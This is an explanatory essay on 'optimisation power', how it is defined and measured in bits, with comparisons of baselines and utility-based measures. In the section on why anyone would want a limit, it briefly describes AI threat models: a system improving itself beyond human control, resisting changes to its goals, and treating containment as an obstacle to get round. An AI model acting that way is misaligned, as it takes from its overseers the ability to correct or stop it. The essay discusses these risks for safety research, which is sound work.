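# Measuring and containing an agent's optimisation power

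## What is an agent's optimisation power, and why would anyone contain it?

An agent's optimisation power is its ability to bring about outcomes it prefers that would otherwise be unlikely. An agent can be a person, a company or an AI system. The term comes from writing on artificial intelligence in the 2000s, chiefly by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People can use it to discuss what a very capable system could do without first agreeing on whether the system thinks. They can also use it to ask whether anyone should limit such a system's power, and how.

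Suppose two mechanics each spend a week in the same scrapyard with the same tools, trying to build a working vehicle. The first builds a car, and the second, who is less skilled, builds a cart. A heap of scrap left alone for a week would have produced neither, so both mechanics have some optimisation power, and the first has more. What an agent can build also depends on its means. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) guessed that he might manage a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but that on a desert island the best he could expect was a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle.

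One common account therefore divides optimisation power into an agent's resources and its efficiency in using them. Resources are whatever the agent can use up, such as computation, time, energy, money, information, tools and other people's help. (Information fits a little awkwardly, since a mechanic who consults a manual still has the manual afterwards.) Efficiency is how much optimisation the agent gets from each unit of resources. The scrapyard example makes it plausible that both matter, but we would need to test whether they simply multiply, so that twice the tools would always mean twice the power.

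### Outcomes, preferences and agents

An outcome is one way things could turn out, and it usually extends beyond the immediate target of an action. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of driving to the supermarket. The driver is aiming for a future in which she does not starve. If she knew the shelves were empty, she would stay at home, even though the supermarket would be in the same place.

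A preference ordering only ranks outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. It can put a burnt dinner below a plain one and a plain one below a good one, but it doesn't show which of the two steps is bigger. A utility function adds this information by giving each outcome a number. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Yudkowsky points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that you can add 3 to all the numbers or multiply them all by 5 and still have the same utility function. So if one agent reaches a utility of 50 and another reaches 40, that doesn't show that the first has done better. The numbers are useful when an agent has to gamble. For example, the choice between a plain dinner for certain and a coin toss between a good dinner and a burnt one depends on how much worse the burnt one is.

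An agent's motivation is what it is trying to bring about, and can be written as an ordering or a utility function. Its ability to bring that about is separate, and most of the argument for containment depends on this distinction.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of outcomes it prefers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes an AI agent more specifically as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals. "Optimisation process" is a wider term for anything that reliably moves the world towards outcomes that rank higher in some ordering, whether or not it chooses. The standard example is natural selection, which has no foresight but has produced organisms that replicate far better than anything built from a random string of DNA would. Yudkowsky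 concedes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that neither evolution nor human beings have consistent utility functions, so calling either an optimisation process is an approximation.

The border between agents and other optimisation processes is not sharp. In the discussion under *Aiming at the Target*, one reader pointed out that a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without planning anything. The same discussion compared a driver who has only a list of turns, and is stuck once a street is closed, with a driver who knows the destination and will find another way round. That ability to recover from an obstacle is a large part of what makes something worth treating as an agent.

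An agent can have power in this sense and still fail, just as a strong player can lose to a stronger one. Yudkowsky claims that when two agents face a powerful enemy, we should expect the more capable one to lose less badly.

### Force, wealth and intelligence

An asteroid that hits a city has no optimisation power, even though it changes the world more than most people ever will. A slight push a year earlier would have made it miss, because nothing about it compensates for the push. Yudkowsky makes the same point about stars. They burn longer and brighter than anything life or human craft has produced, but he says they optimise nothing. One reader objected that stars maximise the production of entropy (roughly, disorder) and so must be optimisation processes. Another replied that if this counted, everything would be an optimisation process and the term would be useless.

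The reply seems right, but the objection does expose a weakness, because anyone can invent an ordering after the event that ranks whatever happened highest. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky offers a test based on prediction. It is useful to regard a process as optimising when its goals are a better guide to where it will end up than a calculation of its exact internal state and actions. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict losing without being able to predict the moves. To predict where the balls on a billiard table will stop, by contrast, you normally have to follow every collision.

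Wealth is harder to separate from optimisation power. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring optimisation power in bits, according to how improbable the result was. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. On the account that splits optimisation power into resources and efficiency, money and high office are resources, because they add to what an agent can bring about, though how much they add depends on who holds them. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of an iPhone benefits from the work of the engineers who designed it, but this explanation fits buying a phone better than inheriting an oilfield.

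Political power is also useful for almost any purpose. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalises a version of this idea. It scores a situation by how well an agent starting there could do on average across a range of reward functions, which are numerical statements of different possible goals. A position that leaves many options open therefore scores higher than a dead end. Optimisation power, by contrast, is relative to the agent's actual preferences. A prisoner whose only ambition is to write a great novel might have little general-purpose power but a good deal of optimisation power.

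Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" for something narrower than optimisation power. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering the future into preferred regions, which Deep Blue could do on a chessboard but not across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains, but less efficiently than human engineers, who are faster and need far less computation.

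MIRI adopted the same working definition. *What is Intelligence?* (2013) illustrates the reason with two agents who can steer the world equally well, one of which needs far more resources to do it. They have the same optimisation power, but the one that uses fewer resources seems more intelligent. So an agent can be rather stupid and still powerful. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the extreme example of a stupid agent with powerful nanotechnology, which would dominate a clever one with human servants. Anybody who worries about what an agent might do should therefore look at its means as well as its cleverness.

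The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. An example from the same discussion is a new AI that can affect the world only by talking to people, compared with a person carrying many weapons. Which has the better resources depends on the circumstances, and partly on how clever each one is.

### Where the term comes from

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name for what he had in mind, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He explained the idea more fully in a series of blog posts in 2008, beginning on 23 June with *Optimization and the Singularity*, later retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. There he described the power of a mind as the ability to hit small targets in a large search space, whether a space of possible futures, as in planning, or a space of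 possible designs, as in invention. For example, randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly not produce even a wheeled cart.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he described how he reached the idea. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without thought or evolution. This third case led him to look for what all three had in common, and he settled on a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible. Part of the definition's appeal was that it avoided the word "goal", which leads people to imagine something that wants things as they do.

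In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky reviewed 71 definitions of intelligence collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg. He dismissed the 18 from dictionaries and the 35 from psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts", but thought better of some from AI researchers. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in an apparently immense search space. Ray Kurzweil had defined it as making the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and Legg and Marcus Hutter as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Together, these definitions contain nearly all the elements of "efficient cross-domain optimization", the phrase Yudkowsky settled on in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* on 28 October 2008.

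He wanted to add a quantity that did not take human beings as its standard, which ruled out IQ tests. He compared using one to the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. MIRI likewise quoted with approval Albus's 1991 demand for a definition that would cover everything from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build.

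The meaning of "optimisation power" has never quite settled. MIRI applied the term to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which blurs the distinction Yudkowsky had drawn between the two. More recently, Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary page from a research group that works on the theory of agents, defined it as optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, which is energy per unit of time. Yudkowsky's sense does not depend on time, which counts as one of the resources, so a slow agent that reaches the same outcome as a quick one has shown just as much power.

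### Why anyone would want a limit

The definition doesn't require an agent's preferred outcomes to be good. If they are bad, the damage depends on the means the agent has. Suppose a builder misreads an address and sets out to demolish the wrong house. With a sledgehammer, he may get through one plaster wall before a neighbour stops him, but with a crew and two excavators, he may demolish the whole house within a few hours.

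In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes an optimiser as a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes, together with a utility function over those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards different outcomes. Looking back, he concluded that an AI with the goal system he designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity to no purpose, converting everything within reach into generic tools, including computers with no programs to run. In 2013 he wrote that whether it is good or bad for an AI to attain great power depends strictly on its goals.

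Yudkowsky argues that being capable does not by itself give a system decent goals. He imagines a machine that can work out how many paperclips would result from any action, with its motors connected so that it always takes the action with the highest count. This agent pursues paperclips, and improving its answers makes it better at getting them without changing what it pursues. The argument shows that such agents are possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

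Most proposals for containment stem from the fear, described by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), that an AI with goals different from ours could improve itself until people can no longer stop it from achieving them. Some writers add that this danger would tend to grow without anyone intending it, because an agent with almost any goal does better with more resources, more information and better thinking, and would have reason to resist changes to the goal itself. Philosophers dispute how strong that tendency is and whether it can support predictions of catastrophe. The case for some kind of limit requires only that goals sometimes go wrong and that correcting them takes time.

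Limiting an agent's optimisation power also limits its benefits. Yudkowsky observes in *Optimization* that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future cannot do humanity much harm or much good.

This raises three practical questions. The first is how to contain an agent, which means keeping its optimisation power, or its reach, below a chosen level. People have contained dangerous forces before. In December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first man-made critical nuclear reaction by slowly drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, and shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. Yudkowsky uses the episode to contrast uranium bricks, which do not try to push the rod back out, with an agent, which may treat the limit as another obstacle to what it prefers and look for a way round it.

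So the second question is whether people can shape what an agent is trying to do, and whether they need to, or whether limiting its power would be enough.

The third concerns the technologies that confer the power. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, rather than the chance that a rogue system escapes control. He also thinks that much of the well-meant work on aligning AI with human aims speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, an AI with no objectionable motives could still lead to disaster if someone used it to make a weapon. People would then have to ask whether they can hold a technology back at all. They might do so through social norms, which are shared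 expectations about conduct that people uphold through approval, blame and exclusion. Where norms fail, the remaining option is suppression, which means preventing, delaying or confining the technology's development or use.

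## How can optimisation power be measured in bits?

To keep an agent's optimisation power below a limit, we need a way to measure it. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by how improbable the result was, in bits. Each additional bit means that an outcome at least as good for the agent was half as likely to happen anyway.

### The calculation

Begin with the agent's preference ordering of the possible outcomes. Then take the default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did not act. Find the outcome that the agent actually achieved, and add together the default probabilities of that outcome and of every outcome ranked level with it or above it. The score is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of that total. If the agent achieved outcome x,

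OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where OP is optimisation power and P is the default probability.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several formulas of this kind, gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which the agent gets the second best. The probability of an outcome at least that good is 2/8, or 1/4. Halving 1 twice gives 1/4, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, and the worst would have scored 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

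In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong quotes the example of a result so good that it would take a million random tries to match. Its score is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot built to tidy a room. The builder puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. The robot tidies the room, so it scores log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits.

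Equally preferred outcomes count together. Someone who wants as many heads as possible from three coins doesn't care which coin lands tails if the other two land heads. Four of the eight possible outcomes have at least two heads, so getting exactly two scores 1 bit. Only one outcome has three heads, so getting three scores 3 bits.

Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the probabilities soon become too small to handle. He points out that randomly rearranging the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Even the probability of typing one particular 100-character sentence by choosing letters and spaces at random is about 1 in 10¹⁴³. That is 475 bits, which is easier to write and compare.

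An agent with no influence will usually score above zero. If the eight equally likely outcomes occur at random, the average score is about 1.1 bits, so a score of one or two bits on a single occasion is not a sign of ability.

The number of bits also doesn't show how hard the task was. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared two problems that each call for a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings pass, and either scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when treated as a music file. Many more strings would pass, so a successful one scores fewer bits, even though most adults could not produce one and a child could solve the first problem. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because we see the solution at once. Somebody who could only submit random strings and learn whether they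 had passed would find it harder than the second. He thinks that what people find impressive is more complicated than optimisation power, and depends a good deal on what people happen to be good at.

### From outcomes to actions

An agent often can't be sure what will come of an action. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore defines the optimisation power of an action as an expected value. You take the score of each outcome that might follow, multiply it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

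OP(a) = Σ P(x given a) × OP(x).

Suppose an action has an even chance of producing the best of the eight outcomes, which scores 3 bits, or the fourth best, which scores 1 bit. The action then scores 2 bits, the same as an action certain to produce the second-best outcome. The scores are equal even if the agent prefers one action to the other, because the formula doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another.

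Taking the expected score helps to separate ability from luck. Suppose a man guesses the results of ten coin tosses and counts anything less than ten correct guesses as failure. If he succeeds, the outcome scores 10 bits, because random guessing succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. But he is also guessing at random, so the expected score of his action is only about 0.01 bits.

In practice you have to estimate the expected score from a limited number of trials. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that works on a small puzzle with eight states and always leaves it in the best state (3 bits) or the second best (2 bits). In three trials it scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of about 2.3. But the machine might reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, which would make its expected score almost 3 bits and the three trials very unlucky.

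### Adding up bits

Bits from independent tasks add together. Suppose an agent gets a result in the top quarter on one task, for 2 bits, and in the top eighth on another, for 3 bits. The default probability of doing that well on both is 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32, which is 5 bits. We can therefore measure what an agent does in one part of the world without first measuring everything else.

The sum is exact only if we count just the joint outcomes that are at least as good on both tasks. An agent that cares about the total may accept a worse result on one task for a better one on the other. Suppose each task has eight equally likely results, worth 1 to 8 points, and the agent gets 7 points on each. Each result scores 2 bits by itself. But an 8 and a 6 would also total 14 points, so six of the 64 possible pairs are at least as good as the agent's, and the joint score is 3.4 bits instead of 4. An agent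 that gets 8 points on both tasks scores the full 6 bits under either count.

Additivity also means that a machine's score grows each time it repeats a task. If a chess program scores 20 bits for winning one game, it scores 2,000 bits for winning a hundred, even though nobody has improved it. Yudkowsky noticed something similar about Deep Blue, whose programmers had to put in their effort only once, while the program had to find good moves again in every game.

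The reader with the puzzle machine suggested using two names. "Optimisation pressure" would be what a system exerted on one occasion, and "optimisation power" would be the pressure you should expect it to exert on an occasion. That seems right for chess programs. Two thousand bits reasonably records what the program has done, but its power is still 20 bits a game. In his *Draft* (2023) of a theory of optimisation, Alex Altair divides by time instead, as Dovetail's glossary does. Dividing by time also stops the program from gaining power by playing more games, but the program's power would double if someone moved it to a computer that played twice as fast. For a single long undertaking, such as a person's life, it's hard to say what would count as one occasion, and we may have to settle for the total.

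### What is the world without the agent?

The default distribution is easy to specify for three coins. In most other cases, someone has to choose what to imagine in the agent's place, and the score can depend almost entirely on that choice. After quoting the one-in-a-million example, Armstrong asked what exactly "a million random tries" meant.

In his article, Yudkowsky sometimes compares the outcome with a random selection from all the possibilities, and sometimes with what would happen without optimisation. A summary of the article in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) compares the outcome with a world from which only the process in question is missing.

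The number of bits can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a night nurse gives a patient the right drug from a cupboard that holds 500. A random choice would be right once in 500 times, so measured against chance she scores about 9 bits. But if she had stayed at home, a colleague would have covered the shift and given the same drug, so compared with a world that lacks only her, she scores close to 0. Compared with a world with no optimisation at all, she would score far more than 9 bits, because without a hospital or a drug cupboard the patient would be much less likely to get the right drug.

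Another problem with random selection is that somebody has to draw up the list of possibilities, and the score depends on what they include. Consider a program that has to print a whole number and prefers small ones, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, the program has beaten 10 billion alternatives and scores 33 bits. With room for twenty digits it scores 66 bits, though the task is no harder. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that if the list has one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a zillion in which they break in different ways, anything that prefers the laws of physics will appear to be a superb optimiser. An infinite list can instead make the score too low. If an agent prefers large numbers and picks a million, there are infinitely many better numbers above it, so simple counting gives it a score of zero.

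Weighting the outcomes by their default probabilities solves this, because outcomes that break the laws of physics have almost no probability and so make almost no difference. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this weighting even when the list of outcomes is short and finite. This requires the default probabilities, which we can get in several ways.

**Taking the agent away** works well for a tidying robot, which we can leave in its box. It is harder to apply to natural selection, or to an agent that has already shaped its surroundings. We have to decide whether to remove the agent now or suppose that it never existed, and whether its body, if it stays where it is, still blocks the doorway. The two worlds also differ in more than the agent's actions, because only one of them contains the agent. We therefore have to describe outcomes in a way that ignores this difference, for example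 by calling the room "tidy" whether or not a robot is standing in it. This doesn't work if the agent cares about its own survival. In a world without the agent, the probability that it survives is 0, so if it does survive in the actual world, its score is infinite.

**The agent stays where it is but does nothing.** This avoids the question of what to do with its body, but it isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. If someone walks away from an online game, the character stands still. If a pilot lets go of the controls, the aeroplane may fly on steadily or crash, depending on whether the autopilot is on. A pilot who lands safely could score many bits in one case and hardly any in the other, even with the same flying.

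We could compare an agent with random noise sent through the same output channel. Suppose an AI can affect the world only through a network connection that carries a billion binary digits a second. We could treat all 2^1,000,000,000 possible signals in each second as equally likely and work out what the world would be like on average. The same method would work for a person if we imagined random signals travelling from the brain down the spinal cord. One advantage is that it keeps physical strength out of the score. A man with a damaged spine can't raise his arm, but random signals from his brain wouldn't raise it either, so the injury doesn't lower his score.

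The main objection to using noise is that random output from a powerful machine is destructive. A car with no driver stays where it is, but a car whose wheel and pedals move at random will soon hit something. Suppose such a car has one chance in 1,000 of getting through an hour undamaged. A driver who wants only to avoid damage can then score about 10 bits by leaving the car parked. The reverse problem seems worse for containment. An agent that wants to flatten a street, and does so with a bulldozer, would score few bits because a bulldozer driven at random would also flatten much of the street.

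One reply is that most random output is harmless. A program that sends gibberish to a text terminal changes little, and noise does damage only when it reaches something people have already built to have large effects, such as a bulldozer. This is true, but the agents people most want to contain are the ones with access to such tools. Noise also needs a definite channel, and a car factory or a species doesn't have an obvious one.

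**One baseline is what an ordinary person would do in the agent's place.** In the discussion under *Meaning and Agency* (2023), a reader said he judged his friends' competence by imagining what a typical person would do in their place. Most of us probably do something like this without noticing, and Yudkowsky thinks it is one reason people have said that AI had made no progress. We give no credit for a solution that comes to us without effort, because it seems likely to happen anyway, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. A program could therefore do far better than chance and still look stupid by this standard.

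The best baseline seems to depend on the purpose. A hospital manager deciding whether to hire another nurse should ask what would happen without her, while an examiner testing her knowledge should compare her answers with random choice. For containment, the most useful baseline is probably the agent's absence or inaction, since the question is usually what would change if people let it act. Two agents' scores can be meaningfully compared only if they are measured against the same kind of baseline.

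### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* finds a more general difficulty in Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. As with Deep Blue, Yudkowsky can predict the outcome but not the turns on the way.

Suppose there are ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and only one route leads to the airport. A driver who turned at random would have one chance in 59,049 of getting there, so the friend scores nearly 16 bits. But Yudkowsky is perhaps 99% sure that the friend will get them there, whichever way the route goes. If we used his beliefs as the baseline, the friend would score about 0.01 bits.

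So the baseline has to exclude Yudkowsky's belief that a capable driver is heading for the airport, while keeping everything else he believes about the roads, the traffic and the car. People can do this easily enough in a case like this one. Demski doubts that there is a general rule for it, because the rule would have to identify the agent before excluding it, which already requires a way to detect agents. If he is right, the measure can be used to check something we already take to be an agent, but not to find agents.

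Demski's alternative uses the observer's honest beliefs. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as an agent pursuing some goal if, were she pursuing that goal herself, she would copy whatever choice she learned he had made. This test doesn't require imagining a world without Bob, but it gives only a yes or a no, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives a number. Demski hoped to partly recover a scale by comparing agents. Carol ranks higher than Bob if Alice would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after hearing Carol's. He hadn't proved that the rankings would always be consistent, and a reader produced a counterexample. Another reader asked whether a good chess player could recognise a weaker one as an agent at all, since she would never copy the weaker player's moves. Demski suggested judging from the standpoint of someone with less time or information, which brings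 back some of the freedom to choose a baseline.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers another way to avoid deleting the agent, which is to treat the agent and the thing it works on as a single system. The system is optimising if it moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed on the way. This is a good test of whether optimisation is happening, but it doesn't by itself give a number of bits or show how much of the optimisation is due to the agent.

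Altair measures optimisation by comparing different histories of the whole system. You run the system from many starting conditions, find the average number of bits it gains, and see how far the history you are interested in exceeds that average. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl scores zero, because every other marble in the bowl does the same. The result depends on which starting conditions you choose. If you included marbles that start on the floor, the marble in the bowl would score above zero.

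Another baseline is the best that an agent could do without observing its environment. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about entropy, which measures how uncertain the state of something is, also in bits. By this theorem, an agent can't reduce the entropy of its environment by more than the best "blind" agent could, plus the number of bits of information that its own actions carry about the environment's initial state.

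The article illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer prints five zeros. Otherwise, it prints its own string. The player wants to make the printed string as predictable as possible. Before anyone plays, the uncertainty is 5 bits. A player who sees none of the computer's digits can reduce it to 4.94 bits at best, by entering any string except five zeros. A player who sees one digit can reduce it to 4.85 bits, and one who sees all five can reduce it to 0.

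An agent that exceeds the blind limit must therefore know something about its surroundings, so we can use the limit to detect knowledge in a machine whose workings we can't inspect. But the theorem is about making the world more predictable, which isn't the same as making it better by the agent's own standards. Someone who stays in bed every day makes their life predictable without necessarily getting what they want. The blind limit can also be so high that even a well-informed agent doesn't exceed it, in which case we can't tell whether the agent knows anything.

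### Is the number about the world or about the observer?

In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to using probabilities at all. It seemed to him that, under such a measure, the more you knew about an agent's workings, the less optimised its results would be. If you wrote an optimisation program and knew exactly where it would end up, it would no longer count as an optimiser. He thought this was as peculiar as defining atoms by how surprised people were to find them. Another reader compared it to saying that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about them.

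The tidying robot shows that part of this rests on a misunderstanding. Suppose the owner reads the robot's program and becomes certain that it will tidy the room. The robot's score is still 11 bits, because she has learned nothing about what the room would be like without it. If she then learns that her children are even messier than she had thought, and lowers the default chance of a tidy room to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. Learning more can raise the score as well as lower it, depending on what she learns about the baseline.

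The critics' stronger complaint was that the 1 in 2,048 is still only the owner's estimate. Somebody who knew everything about the house would know for certain whether the room would be tidy without the robot. They would give the robot a score of 0 if it would be, and an infinite score if it wouldn't. The 11 bits therefore seem to come from the owner's ignorance.

A defender of the measure replied that, instead of relying on imagined worlds, we can run an experiment and compare two outcomes that actually happened. We mess up the room, put the robot in and record what happens. Then we mess up the room in the same way, leave the robot out and record what happens.

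This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the choice of a baseline. One trial without the robot can't show that the chance is 1 in 2,048, because you would have to leave the room alone about 2,000 times before you could expect to find it tidy once. And if everything were the same each time, the result might be too, and we would be back to a score of 0 or infinity. To get a score in between, something has to vary from trial to trial, such as how bad the mess is or who is at home. The experimenter has to decide what varies and by how much. Once she has decided, the frequency of tidy rooms is a fact that anybody can check, and it doesn't depend on how much she knows. The score is like a car's fuel consumption, which is a real property of the car but means little until someone specifies the roads and the speed.

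We can't run the experiment on many of the agents that matter most. For example, nobody can rerun a country's history a few thousand times with and without a particular government. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't calculate exact scores for the vast majority of real problems. He regards the formula as a standard to approximate, much as statisticians treat exact reasoning over all possible hypotheses.

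### Does a high score show that an optimiser was there?

Yudkowsky also wanted to use the measure to detect optimisers. He argued that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimisation process, because a high score means the result would be very surprising without one.

This inference fails if the preference ordering is invented after the event. If you toss a coin 30 times, the exact sequence you get had a probability of about 1 in a billion, so an agent that wanted that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky deals with this by counting the bits needed to describe the agent's preferences. Specifying the sequence that the agent wanted takes 30 bits, so the description explains nothing beyond what you put into it. It is worth supposing that there is an optimiser only if the description of its preferences is shorter than what it lets you predict.

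One of his readers found another fault in the argument, which statisticians know from the misuse of p-values. The score is based on the default probability of the actual outcome *or anything better*, which includes many things that didn't happen. Evidence for an optimiser depends instead on how much more probable the actual outcome was with an optimiser than without one. The reader gave the example of a situation in which any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing at least that well without one was only 1 in 1,024.

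Suppose you suspect a friend of secretly using a computer to play chess online. He wins a game with play as good as he normally manages once in 1,024 games. A modern chess program would have played far better still, so you should be more inclined to believe that he played the game himself. The reader accepted that Yudkowsky's inference would hold if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but that is an extra assumption, and it is false for chess programs. Despite this objection, ten bits is still a fair measure of how good the game was by your friend's usual standards.

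## Can a measure also count how much better an outcome is?

A score in bits measures how unlikely a result was without the agent, but not how much the agent gained by it. Armstrong made this objection in *How to measure optimisation power*. He didn't think an AI was one to fear if its solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

Suppose a courier has 30 parcels to deliver. She could visit the addresses in about 2.7 × 10³² orders. From experience, she picks a route so short that only one order in a billion billion is as short, which scores 60 bits. A computer finds the shortest route, which scores more than 100 bits and saves her two minutes.

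Some of Armstrong's readers replied that nothing was wrong with the measure. One wrote that if a solution is much harder to find and barely better, the universe just doesn't allow much optimisation in that direction. Another imagined a problem whose solutions are all worth between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach the better half, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but Armstrong's point still holds, because to know what an agent could do with another hundred bits, we need to know how much they would improve the outcome in that task.

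Bits can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose two cooks, Ann and Ben, both give a burnt dinner a utility of 0, a plain one 3 and a good one 4, and that by default the three are equally likely. Ann always makes the plain dinner. Ben makes the good one half the time and burns it the other half. Ann does better, with an average utility of 3 to Ben's 2, but she scores 0.58 bits and Ben's expected score is 0.79. The numbers come from *Optimisation Measures*, in which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for a measure that would take account of utility.

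### Why utility is hard to add

A utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so we can't learn anything about the agent from a score that changes with them. Only comparisons between differences in utility stay the same when we change the zero or unit. For Ann and Ben, the step from burnt to plain is always three times as big as the step from plain to good.

Altair ran into this problem in 2012, when he tentatively suggested measuring optimisation power by dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by its current absolute value. He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility was rising and negative when it was falling, and he wanted constant optimisation power to make expected utility grow exponentially. If expected utility rises from 10 to 12 in a year, the score is about 0.2. But we can add 90 to every utility without changing the agent's preferences. Expected utility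 then rises from 100 to 102, and the score falls to about 0.02. If we subtract 10 instead, expected utility starts at zero and the score is undefined there.

Altair suggested that there might be a natural zero, because an agent with no resources can't do anything. That would settle where to start counting, but it isn't obvious that preferences have to match it. Someone could reasonably prefer being penniless and healthy to being rich and in constant pain.

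In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring utility from the worst outcome. Their score is based on the share of the default expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For a good dinner the share is 4 out of 7, which gives 0.81 bits. The score doesn't depend on the utility scale's zero or unit, but it does depend on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose we add a poisonous dinner to the list, with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of being served. The three real dinners are now 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 better than the worst, so the good dinner's share falls to about a third and its score rises to 1.58 bits.

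MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula for this reason, but they got the effect backwards when they wrote that a terrible imaginary outcome could make the score arbitrarily low. Such an outcome makes the differences between the real outcomes negligible, so the score approaches Yudkowsky's, which ignores those differences.

John Wentworth had a more promising idea. He showed in 2021 that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average length of a description. An efficient code gives more common things shorter descriptions, as Morse code does by using a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. In an ideal code, something with probability q takes −log₂ q bits to describe. Wentworth's method turns utilities into probabilities by raising a fixed number, such as 2, to the power of each utility and dividing by the total. The three dinners get probabilities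 of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, so they take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe. Better dinners have shorter descriptions, and a cook who minimises the average description length also maximises expected utility.

The equivalence is sound, but the saving in bits is just a difference in utility, so it shouldn't be read as optimisation power. Replacing a burnt dinner with a good one saves 4 bits because their utilities differ by 4. If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the same replacement saves 8 bits.

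One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defended an absolute scale, arguing that real systems probably don't always choose the best option, but favour better options more strongly when the difference is larger. The size of the utilities could then show how big a difference has to be to affect the system's choices. Another reader asked where this scale would come from. We could perhaps estimate it from how often the system makes mistakes, but it would then reflect the system's reliability as much as the value of its results.

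### Six requirements and what follows from them

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for something like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which turned a vague idea into a quantity measured in bits. In August 2023 they set out six formal requirements for a measure based on the default distribution, the distribution the agent brings about and the agent's utility function:

- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
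- **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- **Invariance under translation.** So does adding the same number to every utility.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** An agent that leaves expected utility where it was scores nothing.
- **Strict monotonicity.** If one action gives higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
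- **Convex-linearity.** If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the scores for the two, and likewise for a biased coin.

Convex-linearity is the least obvious of these. It holds exactly when every outcome has its own score and an action's score is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' scores. Shannon's theory works this way, since each message carries some amount of information and entropy is the average.

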